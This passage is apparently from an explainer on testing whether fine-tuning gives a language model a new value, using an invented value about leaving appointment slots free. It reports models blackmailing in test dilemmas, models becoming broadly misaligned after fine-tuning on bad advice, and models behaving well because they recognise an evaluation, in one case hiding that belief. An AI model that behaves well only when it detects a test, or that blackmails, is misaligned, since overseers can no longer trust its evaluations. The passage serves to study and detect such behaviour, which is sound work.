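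If the rate falls to 10% outside dinners and theatres, training has produced a habit or a rule instead of a value. This isn't evidence for or against reweighting, because a narrow rule can be entirely new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a real example of limited transfer. Anthropic trained it on cases like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

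### Whether the model does what it says

The developer can ask the model what share of appointments it would leave free, then give it a dentist's diary to fill. If it answers a tenth but fills every slot, the fine-tuning documents have probably taught it a fact about how the assistant behaves without changing its priorities. The models with an implanted belief about cheating failed in a similar way.

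If a model both recalls a value it was taught and acts on it, that is better evidence that the training shaped its decisions than either alone. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. However, a model that is playing a character well would do both too, and the character may come from pretraining.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", even from Claude Opus 4.5. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. The developer should ask about the invented value both ways and compare each answer with the diary.

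### Persistence after harmless training

Next the developer fine-tunes the model on something unrelated, such as Python exercises, and repeats the tests. An arbitrary habit, such as dating each answer, is again a useful comparison. If the rate at which the model acts on the value falls from 70% to 60%, while the rate at which it dates answers falls from 95% to 20%, the value has held unusually well.

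Both a new value and a strongly reweighted old one can persist, so the direction of any change is more informative than persistence. A return towards the base model's 6% after neutral training would suggest that fine-tuning had only masked an older tendency, as the theory of elasticity predicts.

Tice and colleagues ran this test on their post-trained models, using 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training rather than drifting back towards their base models. An early draft had reported such a drift after less training, but the larger run did not show it. Some of the new data repeated material the models had already seen, which may have made the test easier to pass.

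A value that survives harmless training may not survive harmful training. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all the models became broadly misaligned, including the one given aligned documents throughout pretraining.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it had become much better at recognising tests. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on close copies of its dilemmas, which may have taught it what a test looks like. OpenAI raises the same concern about documents on alignment, because many describe researchers testing an AI.

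Asking a model whether it suspects a test is not enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn Claude's internal activity into sentences and another to reconstruct the activity from those sentences. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

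For the invented value, the developer can rewrite the new tasks as ordinary work, using real, cluttered booking records. Suppose the model then keeps something back only 25% of the time, compared with 70% before. The clutter alone might explain the drop, so the developer adds a line to the same records saying that this is an evaluation. If the rate stays at 25%, the clutter is the more likely cause. If it rises to 65%, training has taught the model to keep something back for latecomers mainly when it detects an evaluation, and the developer needs to run the same test on the appointment and reservoir tasks before counting those earlier results as evidence of a value.
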